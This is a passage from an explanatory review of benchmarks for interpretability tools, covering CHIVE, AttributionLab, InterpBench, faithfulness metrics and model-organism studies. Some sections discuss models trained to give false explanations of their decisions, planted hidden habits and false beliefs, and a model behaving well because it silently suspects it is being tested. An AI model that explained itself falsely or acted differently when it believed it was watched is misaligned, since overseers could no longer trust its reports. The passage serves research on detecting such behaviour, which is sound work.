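Anyone who can run the target model could answer CHIVE's questions by making the edit and seeing what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues accept that doing well on their test therefore doesn't by itself make a tool useful. They defend the test as a proxy for cases where the answer can't be checked, which is when people most need interpretability tools. For example, people may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. A tool that explains checkable behaviour may deserve more trust in such cases, and failure on checkable behaviour is a bad sign.

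The argument from failure is the stronger half, but it applies mainly to claims about causes. If a tool can't connect a phrase in the prompt to the behaviour that phrase causes, we have little reason to trust it when it links a hidden suspicion to good behaviour. The same tool might still detect that the suspicion is present, an ability CHIVE doesn't test. Activation oracles recovered secret words from specially trained models, and they could do this just by detecting a concept that didn't belong in the conversation.

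Success on CHIVE would be harder to generalise to other kinds of cause. CHIVE includes only behaviour whose cause an agent could find by editing text, and the researchers also filtered out claims with vague mechanisms. Removing the filters didn't change the result for the tools, but every cause was still something in the prompt. A tool could do well on these cases by finding the important phrase, yet fail when the cause is a belief or goal with no counterpart in the text. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the proxy depends on how much the two kinds of cause overlap.

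Defenders of the tools could reply that people use them to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models could guess such hypotheses without seeing the activations. They used four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause, including the Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models whose training data predated the publication. For every case, the first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guesses easier. Still, someone could have come up with the autoencoder's suggestions without looking at the activations.

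A more convincing proxy would use causes that researchers know but a reader can't find in the conversation. If a tool beat a strong reader on these cases, that would show it gets information from the activations that the text doesn't supply.

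## What happens when the right answer is built into the model?

Researchers can build, edit or train a model so that they know how it reaches its answers, then check whether an interpretation recovers the mechanism they planted. This tests the interpretation against the model's design rather than its output. Researchers can also use these models to test output-based scores. A score is flawed if it ranks a wrong interpretation above the correct one.

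### Designing only the data

The easiest approach is to build the right answer into the data. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) made datasets with a known statistical distribution and trained ordinary models on them. This lets researchers calculate quantities such as Shapley values exactly, but the trained model may not use the features the designers had in mind. In an example from *AttributionLab*, images had relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and a network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that correctly gave the centre no credit would have scored lower when compared with the designers' answer.

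Knowing what function a network computes isn't enough either, since 85 different circuits fitted Méloux and colleagues' XOR network perfectly.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues try to solve this by measuring importance on the trained model itself. They compared nine attribution methods on bird silhouettes, time series made from the birds' outlines, and tables with three numerical features. Their "ground truth" for each part of the input is its occlusion score, which is the change in the model's output when that part is removed. They designed the data so that an input with a part removed still resembles the training data. This avoids a major problem with deletion tests, but the methods are still scored against the model's own output.

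For the tables, "removing" a feature meant lowering it by one hundredth of its range. For such a small step, the plain gradient (the rate of change of the output) is almost the same calculation as the reference. It scored 0.98 out of 1, and the next best method scored 0.78. Integrated gradients, which compares the input with an all-zero input, scored 0.64, but that may only mean that it measures something else. The best scores on the other data were much lower, at 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for time series.

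### Setting the weights by hand

The main experiments in *AttributionLab* involve no training. The researchers set every weight of a 17-layer network that counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and names the most common one. To detect a colour, three units each output 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value is right, and the network then computes

$$C = \max(0,\ I_R + I_G + I_B - 2)$$

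which is 1 only if all three match. Each matching pixel adds the same amount to its colour's score, so the right attribution follows from the weights.

The researchers then ranked attribution methods by their agreement with this known answer and by three output-based scores. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, and Insertion adds them. Sensitivity-N removes groups of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of their attribution scores. These are the correlations between each score's ranking and the true one:

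| Network's response to unplanned colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts unpredictably | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The second row is for a network with extra units that respond to any unplanned colour and are connected at random to the counting layers. This imitates a trained network that receives inputs unlike its training data. Insertion was then almost useless for identifying which attribution methods were right. But it was only moderately accurate even when the network ignored unplanned colours, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain all of its errors.

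Small changes in settings also affected the results. Integrated gradients failed the researchers' accuracy threshold with a pure black baseline, but passed with a baseline that matched the images' true background, a slightly lighter near-black. Someone studying an ordinary network wouldn't know which baseline was right.

The random connections are artificial, and nobody knows how closely the connections in trained networks resemble them. The experiment proves that output-based scores can rank methods badly, but it doesn't show how badly they do so in practice.

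### Training a transformer to follow a program

Tracr, a tool from 2023, converts short programs into the weights of a transformer, so we know which algorithm the network runs. However, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero. A circuit search that works on such a network may fail on a trained one, where almost none are zero.

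Gupta and colleagues therefore train new transformers to follow the same programs. They decide in advance which attention heads and MLPs will carry out each step. During training, they perform the same interchange interventions on the program and the transformer, and penalize the transformer if its answer differs from the program's.

An earlier version of this training never tested the components outside the planned circuit. A network that was supposed to compute $3x + 2$ in one component could give the right result on every swap while other components also affected its output. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty for any change in output when they swapped the activations of a component outside the circuit. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result 100% of the time on validation data.

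The collection contains 86 transformers, including one with a simplified version of the John-and-Mary circuit. Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit searches on a subset of them. ACDC clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing, a rival method. Earlier comparisons based on circuits described by humans had not established which was better. A faster search that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly in its basic form, but a version using integrated gradients was competitive with ACDC.

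So a search guided by outputs can find a planted circuit. But these models suit ACDC, which looks for connections that are harmless to replace. Unlike ordinary networks, they were trained so that replacing anything outside the circuit is harmless.

### Editing what a model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use edited models to test metrics that score the faithfulness of written explanations. For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. They then give a metric the first model and two explanations, one for each profession. The metric should give the researcher explanation a higher score. It can't do this just by checking that the explanation agrees with the answer, because both explanations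 do.

They call the success rate diagnosticity:

$$D = \frac{\text{pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They tested seven metrics on four tasks with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. These are some of the results for the fact-checking task:

| Metric | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Replace it with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 |
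| Reword it | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| CC-SHAP, for chains of thought | 0.559 | 0.598 |
| Insert a random word in the question | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Rewording was the most reliable metric. It scored above the 0.5 expected by chance for both models on every task, but the difference was statistically significant in only five of the eight cases. No metric was significantly better than chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The dots test was the best metric for Qwen but did much worse than chance for Gemma.

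Scores at or near zero mean that a metric rarely distinguished the explanations, not that it rated the false one higher. Ties count as failures, and a metric that can only output "faithful" or "unfaithful" will usually give both explanations the same label. When Zaman and Srivastava used the cutting test in this yes-or-no form, its score for Qwen fell from 0.752 to 0.030.

The results also assume that the edits worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt. They checked the edits by testing whether the model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. The explanation labelled "faithful" may therefore often have been the wrong one for analogies, so CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 for Gemma on that task is hard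 to interpret.

When they edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt, the dots test's score on fact-checking fell from 0.824 to 0.459. They report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods' scores on this task and conclude that the choice of method makes little difference. But that correlation comes from two metrics that scored close to zero with both methods. Among the other six scores, it is about −0.37. These results are much stronger evidence that the metrics are unreliable than evidence for any ranking of them.

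### Hidden rules with true and false explanations

The strongest test of interpretability tools in this group also controls what the model says about its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled facts. Each copy learned a different decision tree that used one to four of those facts. A third of the copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give false explanations based on irrelevant facts, and a third learned no explanations.

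For each copy, GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and wrote down a rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict 90 more decisions. The no-internals baseline used the same ten decisions and nothing else. These are the percentages of correct predictions:

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
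| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching passes credit for the answer back through the network to each input. The logit lens treats activations from earlier layers as if they came from the last layer and converts them into words.

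When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking the model for one was the best method. Otherwise, relevance patching and the plain gradient helped by about 3 to 5 points, and the other tools made little difference. Relevance patching had its largest advantage, about 10 points, when the predictor had seen only three decisions. When the rule had four facts, every method was close to guessing, at 57–61%.

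Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that lists decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a vote among them. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5% in the three conditions without access to the model's internals, so in the last condition it almost matched relevance patching. However, the program had an advantage because it correctly assumed that the rule was a tree.

Relevance patching led more clearly in identifying which facts the rule used. It scored 78.4 out of 100 for models without explanations, compared with 68.0 for the vote and 61.6 for GPT-5.1 with the ten decisions alone. Knowing the right facts didn't always improve the predictions, because GPT-5.1 still had to guess the cut-offs, such as the price above which the model refuses to buy.

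Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. In the car models, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored. It gave some facts high scores whether or not the model used them.

Attribution methods are well suited to finding a rule about labelled inputs, so these results don't show that the other tools would be useless for finding a hidden goal. They do suggest a gap in CHIVE, the test based on behaviour nobody planted, because none of the three tools that failed there was an attribution method.

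### Does the training method decide the result?

Researchers call models trained to have a known behavior "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. The comparison holds only if a planted behavior resembles one that arises on its own.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that different versions of the same habit appeared about equally often. They then looked for the habits with four tools, including activation oracles.

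The oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in these models. The researchers then trained new models from a different family to imitate the first group's answers. The new models showed the habit about as often, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% for models that had acquired the habit through changes to part of a developer's original training data. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual methods may leave traces because the training texts have an unnatural style.

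Other researchers had recommended mixing in unrelated text to hide such traces. Across eight comparisons, this made the oracles substantially less accurate in two and more accurate in two, and it made little difference in the other four. The best results generally required comparing the model with an earlier version that lacked the habit, which an auditor of a real model may not have.

Training can also make a model harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of Zhong and colleagues' models had lost some of their general abilities. Their average score for ordinary conversation was 86% of the original Gemma's, and a language model could distinguish their maths reasoning from Gemma's about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues retrained them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The new models followed the same rules but kept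 more of their abilities, and the language model's success rate fell to about 55%, close to guessing.

The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most, so its failure in the original test may have been partly due to the models. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues trained models to have a gender bias in medical questions, and a similar tool detected less of the bias in the models with better conversational ability.

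Chance also affects the results. Wang and colleagues ran the relevance-patching procedure five times on one model with a three-fact rule and got predictions between 47% and 87% accurate. Zhong and colleagues averaged over 240 models in each condition, so their gains of a few points can be meaningful, but a gain of that size on one model would not be.

### Does checking the planting reopen the circle?

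Researchers have to confirm that the model learned the planted process, and they usually do this by checking its outputs. Zhong and colleagues kept models that matched their rule on more than 95% of validation examples. Szablewski and colleagues counted how often the habit appeared. Zaman and Srivastava compared the probabilities a model gave to two explanations.

This only partly brings back the original circularity. The designers choose the rule before anyone interprets the model, so an interpretation can't match it just by repeating the model's answer. Outputs are also sufficient evidence for claims about behaviour. If the ten facts vary independently and the model's decisions change with three of them, those three matter, however the model uses them. Zhong and colleagues' score for finding the right facts requires only this behavioural evidence. They say explicitly that they don't claim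 their models store the rules as decision trees.

Circularity returns when researchers treat the planted rule as a description of the model's internal process. Suppose 100 models pass the output check, but 20 of them reach the same answers by a different process. A perfect tool would report the real process every time and score 80%. Someone who ignored the internals, worked out the planted rule from the answers and reported it for every model would score 100%. Comparing tools with a predictor that has no internal access shows that this shortcut works, but it doesn't correct the 20 wrong labels.

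Gupta and colleagues' check is harder to pass because they change activations inside the network before they read its output. They also fix each component's role before training, so they can't make any algorithm fit by choosing a flexible enough map afterwards. A network running a different process would pass only if it gave the program's answer after every swap they tried. That process could still differ from the program in how a single component does its job, or on inputs outside the task.

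Only networks with hand-set weights need no such check, but they are the least like the models people want to understand. *AttributionLab* therefore counts a failure as evidence against a method but doesn't treat a pass as proof that the method works elsewhere. For trained models, Szablewski and colleagues recommend planting the same habit in several ways, including by imitation, and testing each tool on every version. If a tool found the habit in all of them and did better than someone who saw only the outputs, its success would be much less likely to depend on one training method.
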